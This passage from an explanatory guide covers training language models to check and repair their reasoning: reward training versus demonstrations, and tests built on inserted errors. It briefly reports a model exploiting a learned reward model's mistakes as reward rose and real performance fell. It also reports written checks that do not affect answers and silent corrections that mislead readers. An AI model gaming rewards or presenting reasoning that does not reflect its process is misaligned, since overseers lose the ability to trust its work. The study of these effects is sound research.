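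Some checks in the training data should pass. If every "let me check" finds a mistake, the model may learn that checking means finding something wrong, and start to retract correct steps. The final check in the sample above avoids this by keeping one candidate, 9, and rejecting the other, 2. Clean solutions can also include passing checks on intermediate steps. For example, after writing (x−9)(x−2), the expert can multiply out, confirm that the middle term is −11x, and carry on.

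## Choosing between demonstrations and reinforcement learning

A correction sample teaches a model to check its work by showing it an example of a check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can strengthen checking that nobody demonstrated, as long as the model already checks its work sometimes and gets more answers right when it does.

### How a reward for answers can strengthen checking

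The usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same problem. For √(x+7) = x−5, with a group of eight, it might go like this:

1. The model writes eight attempts. In three of them it tests the candidates 9 and 2 in the original equation. In the other five it stops at "x = 9 or x = 2".
2. A program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that ends with 9 alone. Two of the attempts with a test succeed. The third makes a slip in the substitution and fails, as do the five without a test.
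3. As in the earlier example of two successes in eight, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and training shifts the model towards the successes.

The program never looked for a test. But the weights of the three attempts that contain one add up to about +2.9, and the weights of the other five add up to about −2.9, so the model becomes more likely to test its candidates. For any feature of the text, the total is

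n × (success rate with the feature − average success rate) / standard deviation

where n is the number of attempts that have the feature. Here that is 3 × (0.67 − 0.25) / 0.43.

The formula works the same way for bad habits. If the two successful attempts had kept the larger candidate without checking it, that shortcut would have gained about +3.5. The training set therefore needs some equations like √(x+7) = 5−x, where the larger candidate is wrong.

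Developers limit how much one group of attempts can change the model. In the quantum field theory study, Woodward and colleagues stopped rewarding further increases once a successful attempt had become 1.28 times as probable as before. A useful habit therefore has to appear in many groups. If the model tests its candidates in 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight will contain a test. If it does so once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 12,500 problems, with eight attempts at each, to see one test.

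### What changed in DeepSeek's model

The best-known case is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they trained it without demonstrations, starting from a base model with 671 billion parameters that had only been through pre-training. They used groups of 16 attempts, with a reward based on the final answer and a simple format. They skipped fine-tuning partly because human-written answers often leave out reflection and verification. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a contest for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

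R1-Zero also used more words associated with reflection as training went on. The researchers counted ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "check" and "but", and the total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps.

These counts are weaker evidence than the accuracy. The responses grew much longer over the same period, and longer text contains more uses of "but" whether or not the model checks anything. The rise in "wait" also came at about the time the researchers doubled the maximum response length, which made responses suddenly longer.

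Their main example of reflection resembles the square-root example. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a+x)) = x when a is greater than 1. Squaring twice gives an equation of degree four. For a = 3, it has four real solutions, but only x = 1 satisfies the original equation. Partway through, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again. The published excerpt ends while the model is repeating the same two squarings, so it shows the model starting over but not correcting an error.

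The base model may already have been able to reflect. The fivefold rise implies that it used some of these words before reinforcement learning, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its pre-training text contained many reasoning traces and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero is therefore poor evidence that a reward can create reflection from nothing, but much better evidence that a reward for final answers can make reflection frequent without anyone writing it out.

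DeepSeek's released model, R1, did start with demonstrations, because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand conversational traces raised its AIME accuracy to 59.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0%. Demonstrations alone closed about 70% of the gap in AIME accuracy between the base model and R1-Zero.

### Why two models gained differently

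The habits a model starts with can decide how much it gains. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave the same reward training to two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. (The researchers used an older method, in which a second model predicts the average reward, and say that other methods gave similar results.)

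They looked for four behaviours in the models' text. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32:

- Verification: working out a combination and comparing the result with 32.
- Backtracking: dropping a combination that isn't working and trying another.
- Setting subgoals: deciding to make 8 first.
- Working backwards: noticing that 32 is 8 × 4, so that 25, 30 and 3 have to make 8.

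Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small Llama model, but still rarely backtracked.

To test whether this explained the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed chosen behaviours. After this "priming" with examples that included backtracking, the same reward training brought Llama up to Qwen's level or beyond. Llama stayed at 30–35% when primed with empty traces or with filler of the same length, so longer output alone was not enough. Priming with empty traces also stopped Qwen from developing the behaviours.

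Solutions with wrong answers worked as well for priming as solutions with right ones. But a wrong answer in Countdown doesn't imply faulty checking. A solver can work out 25 + 30 − 3 × 4 = 43, correctly see that 43 is too high, and still never find a better combination. The result therefore shows that a priming example need not reach the right answer, but leaves open whether its checks must be correct.

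When the examples contained all four behaviours, reward training increased verification and backtracking and reduced the other two. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing that a result was "too high" and went straight to the next combination. Someone counting checking words would have taken this to mean that Qwen was checking less.

Priming on a game as narrow as Countdown might teach habits that don't carry over, so Gandhi and colleagues also gave Llama further pre-training on mathematical web pages selected for the four behaviours. It again caught up with Qwen. Llama could evidently learn the habits from ordinary mathematical writing, though this was only one small model tested on one game.

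### Reward training after bad demonstrations

Another experiment seems to show that demonstrations need hardly any content. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Most versions contained planted errors. They then applied reward training to each resulting model and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

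| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning (%) | After reward training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0 |
| Correct solutions | 43.6 | 60.7 |
| Solutions that all contain errors, average | 13.8 | about 60 |
| Eight false sums | – | 69.3 |

The false sums were three-line traces, such as one that gave 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. The researchers conclude that a model learns the form of a solution from fine-tuning and then finds the reasoning during reward training.

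The 69.3% is probably partly luck, since eight correct sums in the same format led to only 60.9% and false arithmetic is unlikely to be better training data. But every kind of fine-tuning beat the 35.0% scored without it, partly because the model produced badly formatted traces before fine-tuning. This also helps explain why fine-tuning worked here when empty traces gave no benefit on Countdown. A grade-school problem usually has a direct route to the answer, so a model that has learned the format can work out the solution. Countdown requires a search, which Llama rarely did.

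Misra and colleagues scored only final answers. Some of their corrupted solutions paired a false trace with a correct answer. Accuracy recovered after those too, but the reasoning may not have. A model that rejects x = 2 because it supposedly makes the expression under the root negative still answers 9 and gets its reward.

Reward training can also fail to restore accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short solutions to about 1,000 difficult problems, and its average on competition-level tests fell from 24.6% to 16.3%. Reward training on the same problems then raised it only to 17.4%, probably because the model rarely solved such hard problems, so few groups of attempts contained a success to learn from.

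### Backtracking in the physics study

Woodward and colleagues measured how each kind of training affects backtracking. Their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned from R1's traces to reason at length. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems in quantum field theory. They fine-tuned another on correct traces that a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, generated for the same problems.

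They then counted phrases such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake" in 100 attempts at each of 80 new problems. These are the averages per trace:

| Model | All attempts | Correct attempts | Incorrect attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| After reward training | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 |

Reward training barely changed the overall rate of backtracking, but a larger share of it occurred in attempts that succeeded. Woodward and colleagues interpret this as the model spending more effort on problems it can solve and less on hopeless loops.

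Part of the change may simply be due to the model solving more of the harder problems. Its accuracy on these problems rose from 39% to 54%, and the newly solved ones were probably harder than those it could solve before. If it had backtracked as often in the new successes as in the old failures, the average for correct attempts would have risen from 12.9 to about 18 without any change in how it worked. Comparing attempts at the same problem before and after training would distinguish the two explanations.

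The drop in backtracking after fine-tuning is harder to dismiss. The fine-tuned model solved even more of the problems (58%), but it backtracked less in both correct and incorrect attempts. The choice of demonstrations may have contributed. The starting model's correct traces contained far less backtracking than its incorrect ones, so keeping only correct traces from the larger model probably removed many examples of recovery. The larger model may also have worded its corrections in ways that the 13 search patterns missed.

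The fine-tuned model backtracked less than the reward-trained model but was more accurate on problems like those in training. On problems adapted from textbooks and exercise books, however, the fine-tuned model scored 10.1%, compared with 14.4% for the reward-trained model and 8.8% for the starting model. On problems from physics papers, they scored 19.5%, 25.0% and 19.1%, respectively. We would expect this pattern if recovering from errors matters most on unfamiliar problems, but the fine-tuned and reward-trained models also differed in other ways.

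Wei and Kim's theorem concerned demonstrations with no backtracking. Here the demonstrations came from a model that reasons at length, and the rate still fell by 40%. Nobody has run the same comparison with short human solutions.

### What long traces can teach

The strongest results for demonstrations come from long traces written by models. Li, Cao and others (2025) concluded that the structure of these traces matters, not their content. Structure means how the steps build on, test and return to one another. Deng and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models can learn from traces with factual errors, which fits the Countdown result. But a model that Chandra and colleagues trained on solutions full of false formulas did worse than it had before training.

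Deng and colleagues also cite research in which small, carefully chosen sets of long traces were often sufficient. One such set, s1K, has 1,000 difficult problems. But when they fine-tuned their own 7-billion-parameter model on a version of s1K with R1's long traces, the model's average score fell from 24.6% to 16.6%, almost the same as with the short solutions. Small models also did poorly with long traces in earlier experiments, so s1K may suit larger models better.

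None of this supports buying short expert solutions as they stand. The argument from structure depends on traces that contain checks and returns to earlier steps, and the four-line solution in the square-root example contains neither. A model trained on a thousand such solutions would learn the structure of a finished argument.

One result suggests that training a model on clean versions of its own work can harm it. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let two models try problems repeatedly, showing each model its last attempt and whether it was correct. The models then rewrote the correct answers as self-contained solutions, without the earlier attempts. Fine-tuning on these solutions lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 84.1% to 76.9% for one model and from 89.1% to 81.3% for the other, although scores in coding and science rose.

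The researchers attribute the loss to training on solutions written with help when the model is later used without it. They did not test a version that kept the failed attempts, so the loss can't be attributed to removing them. Their preferred method trains the model on its own unaided answers. A copy of the model, given an earlier attempt and its verdict, is used to identify which tokens would be more likely with that information. This method raised the same scores to 91.9% and 90.6%.

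### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether reward training adds abilities or sharpens those a model already has. Yue and others argued in 2025 that it sharpens existing abilities, and Deng and colleagues cite them when describing reward training as a way to close the gap between a model's usual performance and its best over many attempts. Guo and colleagues describe reflection as emerging during training, though they also credit the base model with much of the potential.

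Sharpening should raise the chance that one attempt succeeds but hardly change the chance that at least one of many does. The physics study gives mixed evidence for this. On TPBench, a private set of human-written problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 25.7% to 31.4%, while the chance of at least one success in five attempts rose only from 40.3% to 41.1%. On the textbook problems, the chance of at least one success in five rose from 21.1% to 29.5%, which looks more like added ability.

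Five attempts per problem are too few to show the most a model can do. Chen and colleagues allowed 24. A model that received group-based reward training while making its attempts solved 77.8% of problems at least once, compared with 77.4% for plain repeated sampling. For a second model, the figures were 78.0% and 78.2%. These results favour the view that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities a model already has, but the training was brief and changed only small additions to the model. A fair test would need hundreds of attempts per problem, before and after a full training run.

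Sharpening may be enough for someone who wants a model that checks its work. A model that tests its candidates once in a hundred attempts has the ability, but a user who asks only once will almost never see it.

### Rewarding agreement with an expert's steps

Ordinary reward training learns nothing from a problem when all the attempts fail. Deng and colleagues' method, Supervised Reinforcement Learning, gets a signal from such problems by rewarding agreement with an expert's steps. In their mathematics experiments, the expert was R1. The method works as follows:

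1. Divide the expert's solution into numbered steps.
2. Give the model the problem and the expert's steps up to some point.
3. Have the model reason in its own words and then write the next step.
4. Score that step by its similarity to the expert's, and ignore the reasoning.
5. Compare the scores within a group of attempts and update the model as before, dropping groups whose scores are nearly equal.

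The similarity is 2M/T, where M is the number of characters in matching blocks and T is the total length of both texts. Suppose the expert's next step is (x−9)(x−2)=0 and the model writes (x−6)(x−3)=0. Each has 12 characters and 10 of them match, so the incorrect factoring scores 20/24, or 0.83. A model that correctly uses the quadratic formula and writes x=(11±7)/2 scores less than 0.3. Because the reward measures resemblance, it can favour a wrong step over a correct alternative.

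The method still did better than fine-tuning on the same 1,000 problems. These are averages over several competition-level scores:

| Training | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on long traces | 16.6 |
| Reward for final answers | 24.5 |
| Final answers, starting near the end of the solution | 26.6 |
| Agreement with expert steps | 26.9 |
| Agreement with expert steps, then final answers | 28.3 |

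The paper gives 27.6 for the fifth row, but the scores it lists average 26.9. The differences among the last three rows are small, and two of the tests have only 30 problems. Without step 5's filter, agreement with expert steps scored 24.7%, no better than the untrained model.

The fourth row describes a simpler way to use an expert solution. The model first receives nearly all of the solution and only has to finish it. It then starts from earlier and earlier points. In the square-root example, it might first start from "x = 9 or x = 2" and have to test the candidates.

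Deng and colleagues show examples of their trained model pausing to verify an answer, but they don't count how often it does this. If an expert solution doesn't include a written test, the model would get no reward for writing one as a step, though it could still test the candidates in its unscored reasoning.

### Which method to use

Before choosing, a buyer should run the starting model about 32 times on each of a few hundred problems, count the successes, and read some of the successful solutions to see whether they include checks. A model that fails all 32 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it, because its true success rate could be as high as 9%.

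If a program can check the answers and the model sometimes succeeds, reward training is the better choice for strengthening checks. Experts should then spend their time on problems with reliable answers, including some that shortcuts get wrong. Problems can also require the check itself, as in "Which candidates does squaring produce, and which of them fail?", where a model that reaches 9 by luck earns no reward. If the successful attempts contain no checks, the buyer should first fine-tune the model on some solutions that do. The choice may still depend on computing time. In the physics study, reward training took 640 hours of processor time, while fine-tuning took 5, plus 144 to generate all the demonstrations the researchers collected.

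If only experts can judge the answers, training should rely mostly on demonstrations, and these need to include the checks, failed attempts and repairs that finished solutions omit. A second model can be trained to imitate the experts' judgments and supply rewards, but the first model may learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. Guo and colleagues saw such a reward rise while performance on programming problems fell. They used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

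Some of these tasks can be made checkable. Woodward and colleagues turned physics derivations into short programs and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution, usually on five inputs. Generating and reviewing each problem cost about 25 cents. The problem statements need careful wording, since some of theirs gave away part of the method, and removing those hints lowered the trained model's score from about 60% to 54%.

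If the model never succeeds, the remedy that takes the least effort is to train it on easier problems. Training on the easy physics problems raised accuracy from 27% to 43% on the medium set, but only from 0.3% to 1.2% on the hard set. Showing the model its failed attempts can also help, because independent attempts often repeat a mistake. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, feedback on the previous answer cut the rate of repeating it from 63% to 36%.

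Expert solutions are most valuable for the remaining problems, where none of the model's attempts succeed yet. The model can start partway through a solution or earn rewards for matching its steps, and the buyer can switch to rewarding final answers once some attempts succeed. In both cases, the expert should write the test of the candidates as a separate step, so that the model has to produce it.

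## Testing whether a model detects, checks and recovers

Final accuracy can't show whether a model has learned to notice and repair its mistakes. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 30 of 100 solutions and repairs none, while another makes a mistake in 40 and repairs 10. Both score 70%. Counting words such as "wait" doesn't show it either, because a model can write them without checking anything.

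A more direct test puts a mistake at a known place and lets the model continue.

### Inserting an error

For √(x+7) = x−5, the tester could begin the model's solution like this:

x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25
x² − 11x + 18 = 0
(x − 6)(x − 3) = 0

The model then continues as though it had written these lines itself. In other runs, which serve as controls, it continues from a correct copy that ends in (x − 9)(x − 2) = 0. Without these controls, a model that objects to everything would appear to perform very well.

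*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes a test set of this kind, with one subtle error in the opening step of each of 100 competition problems. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) instead interrupts models' own traces at fixed points, using 600 problems that all nine models had already solved. Using solved problems is worth copying, because a model's failure on a problem it could never solve doesn't show whether it can recover from an error. Errors can also be missing steps, which *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) includes among its five kinds of disturbance. A tester could omit the check of candidate solutions by going straight from "x = 9 or x = 2" to "so the solutions are 9 and 2".

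The tester scores four things separately:

- **Detection:** the model indicates that something is wrong.
- **Location:** it names the first faulty step. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measures the distance between that step and the one the model names. A model that blames "x = 6 or x = 3" instead of the factoring is one step late.
- **Repair:** it goes back to a sound line and continues correctly to the answer.
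- **False alarms:** it objects to a sound solution.

A test should check whether the model fixed the error in the written solution as well as in the answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the right answer while leaving the inserted error in the trace. A model that detects more errors also doesn't necessarily correct more. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the older model GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The Claude model apparently fixed many errors that it had not reported. Such silent corrections should be counted separately, because they help someone who wants the answer but mislead someone who reads the solution.

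### Working out the scores

Suppose a model continues 200 faulty solutions and 200 sound ones. It detects 120 of the errors, repairs 90 of those, and flags 20 of the sound solutions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Repair, once detected | 90 / 120 | 75% |
| Recovery | 90 / 200 | 45% |
| False alarms | 20 / 200 | 10% |

In use, most solutions may be sound, so even a model with these respectable-looking rates can raise more false flags than correct ones. Among 1,000 solutions with 50 faulty ones, the model would correctly flag 30 and wrongly flag 95, so only 24% of its flags would be right. If a fifth of the false flags lead it to change a right answer to a wrong one, it would lose 19 right answers and gain about 22. With 40 faulty solutions instead of 50, it would lose slightly more than it gained.

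In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers, improving 233 and worsening 342. When a right answer became wrong, it was usually because the model saw a problem that wasn't there (69.6% of cases). The harm was greatest on easy questions, where more of the original answers were right.

Recent models vary in how much they benefit from reviewing their own choices. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulation matter. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its choices, it corrected 31 errors and introduced 10 new ones, a clear gain. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

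### When a weak checker still helps

A false alarm costs much less if the model simply tries the step again. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analysed this case. Their model proposes a step, judges it, and makes a fresh attempt if it rejects the step. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, e₋ the chance of rejecting a right step and e₊ the chance of accepting a wrong one. The chance that an accepted step is right is then

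μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

With μ = 0.9 and the error rates from the example above (e₋ = 0.1, e₊ = 0.4), this comes to 0.953. Over ten steps, the chance of a fully correct solution rises from 35% to 62%, and the solution takes about 12 attempts instead of 10. Checking helps whenever the checker is better than chance, meaning e₋ + e₊ is below 1. The result assumes unlimited attempts and a model that doesn't keep proposing the same wrong step, which language models often do.

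Yu and colleagues also trained very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. Learning to judge steps often made the models better at multiplication, even when they did no checking during the test. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy on problems like those in training, but it didn't make the multiplication models better judges. They rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones, so a buyer who looked only at the false alarm rate would have thought their judgment had improved.

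### Finding the first error in someone else's solution

The first-error scores in the earlier comparison of step labels come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions written by language models. Mathematicians marked the errors, and the researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five mathematicians agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions, which probably removed many of the cases that were hardest to judge.

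The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions (a) and on sound ones (b), or 2ab/(a+b). A model that approves everything gets zero. If the model located the right step in 100 of its 120 detections in the invented test, a would be 50% and b 90%, for an F1 of 64%.

In 2024 GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9. Both models are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to the strongest current models, but the split between faulty and sound solutions is still informative. *GPRM* (2026) reports that on the hardest set o1-mini got 74.8% of the faulty solutions and 91.7% of the sound ones right, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which approved nearly everything, got 19.0% and 96.3%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also found errors harder to identify than sound work, although its trained checker beat a prompted language model by 8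 to 14 points. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a harder test that uses leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems.

Among solutions with right answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems in the hardest set.

### The same error in two places

In ProcessBench, the instructions tell the model to look for an error. While solving a problem, it has to decide to look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated this difference by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The "blind spot" is

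1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer to 1.9% of grade-school problems when the error was in its own reply and 65.2% when it was in the user's message, so its blind spot was 97%. The average over three datasets and 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. These are the models' average accuracies:

| Position of the error | Trivial questions (%) | Grade-school problems (%) | Competition problems (%) |
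|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's reply, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often fix errors that they left uncorrected without it. However, the measure uses only faulty solutions, so it can't show whether "Wait" also makes a model abandon sound ones. It also scores only the final answer, so a model that ignores the user's error and solves the problem from scratch gets full credit.

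Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no correction words. In two sets of traces from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui attributes the lack of correction words in ordinary datasets to people's preference for polished answers. As a test, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

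Part of that reduction is misleading, because the blind spot also shrinks when accuracy after the user's error falls, even if self-correction doesn't improve. On grade-school problems, accuracy after the model's own error rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but accuracy after the user's error fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. A tester should therefore report both accuracies.

Inserted errors may also be easier to fix than a model's real ones. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest. A later paper, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), found that attributing a claim to someone else helped more than telling the model to distrust itself. That experiment had only 30 cases per setting, and someone first had to locate the faulty claim.

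### Whether a second look changes the answer

Reasoning models have a small blind spot in Tsui's test, but they seldom change their own answers. For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and examined the reflections the models wrote after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

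A good checker should confirm right answers, so the 90% is partly due to good first attempts. The accuracy gain relative to the length of the reflection is more informative, since reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These figures also leave out errors that a model corrects before reaching its first answer. A model that writes x² − 25 and corrects it on the next line is counted as succeeding on its first try.

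*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an even smaller benefit for DeepSeek-R1. Checking after the first answer fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format.

Kang and colleagues then tried to teach models to correct their wrong answers. They fine-tuned two models on solutions to about 6,000 problems, varying the share of solutions in which reflection had fixed a wrong answer from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the chance that a model would follow a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend. In another experiment, training on solutions with more reflection raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, nearly all because the first answers improved.

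This seems to contradict Tsui's result, but the experiments differ. All of Kang and colleagues' training solutions contained plenty of reflection, even those that only confirmed an answer, whereas Tsui started with a model that rarely corrected itself. Kang and colleagues also counted repairs of the models' own mistakes, not planted ones. Correction data can probably make a model recheck its work more often, but the model may still miss a mistake that comes from something it doesn't understand.

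### Whether the written check affects the answer

A model may write a check and then not use it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls such checks decorative and includes cases in which a model did not use its own verification and gave a wrong answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could predict two large models' final answers from internal activity long before the answers appeared in the text, especially on easy recall questions. But backtracking appeared almost only in responses where the answer predicted from internal activity had shifted sharply, which suggests that the models really were uncertain.

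A model can change strategy because it is really uncertain and still not benefit from the change. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied more than a million traces and found that models rarely changed strategy partway through and that doing so seldom improved accuracy.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls written reasoning causal if its steps affect the answer, and faithful if it also includes every important influence on the answer. Faithfulness is hard to establish because, as *SIFT* (2026) notes, nobody can observe it directly. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that even a match between the text and the model's internal concepts isn't enough, so they remove the shared concepts and measure whether the answer becomes less probable.

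A buyer without access to the model's internals can edit the text instead. In the square-root example, the buyer changes "For 2, the left side is 3 and the right side is −3" to "For 2, both sides are 3" and lets the model finish. If it now answers "9 and 2", the written check affected the answer. If it points out the false line and answers 9, it has checked the edited line. If it answers 9 without comment, the written check may have had no effect on the answer, or the model may have corrected the line silently.

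### A short acceptance test

The buyer compares the trained model with the same model before training.

1. Choose 200 new problems that both versions usually solve, including some that defeat shortcuts, like √(x+7) = 5−x. Prepare a sound opening and a faulty one for each. Use mistakes the model really makes where possible, and include missing checks.
2. Have both versions continue from identical text with identical settings. The service has to let the tester write the start of the model's reply, which many commercial ones don't allow.
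3. Hide which version wrote each continuation, and score detection, location, repair and false alarms. If a language model does the scoring, test it first. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) deletes the last quarter of a solution and reattaches the right answer, to see whether the judge objects.
4. Compare the versions case by case. With 200 cases, a detection rate of 60% is uncertain by about 7 points either way, but cases on which the versions differ are more informative. If the trained version catches 25 errors that the original missed and misses 10 that it caught, the probability of so uneven a split by chance is about 0.02.
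5. Let both versions solve another few hundred problems from the start. Record final accuracy, errors that they made and repaired themselves, and right answers that they abandoned.

Before seeing the results, the buyer should estimate how often the model will make mistakes in use and calculate the answers gained and lost, as with the 1,000 solutions above. A trained model can score higher in step 5 and still recover from fewer inserted errors than the original model. Such a model probably makes fewer mistakes on familiar problems but leaves a larger share of them uncorrected, which makes it a worse choice if the buyer needs it for long or unfamiliar problems.
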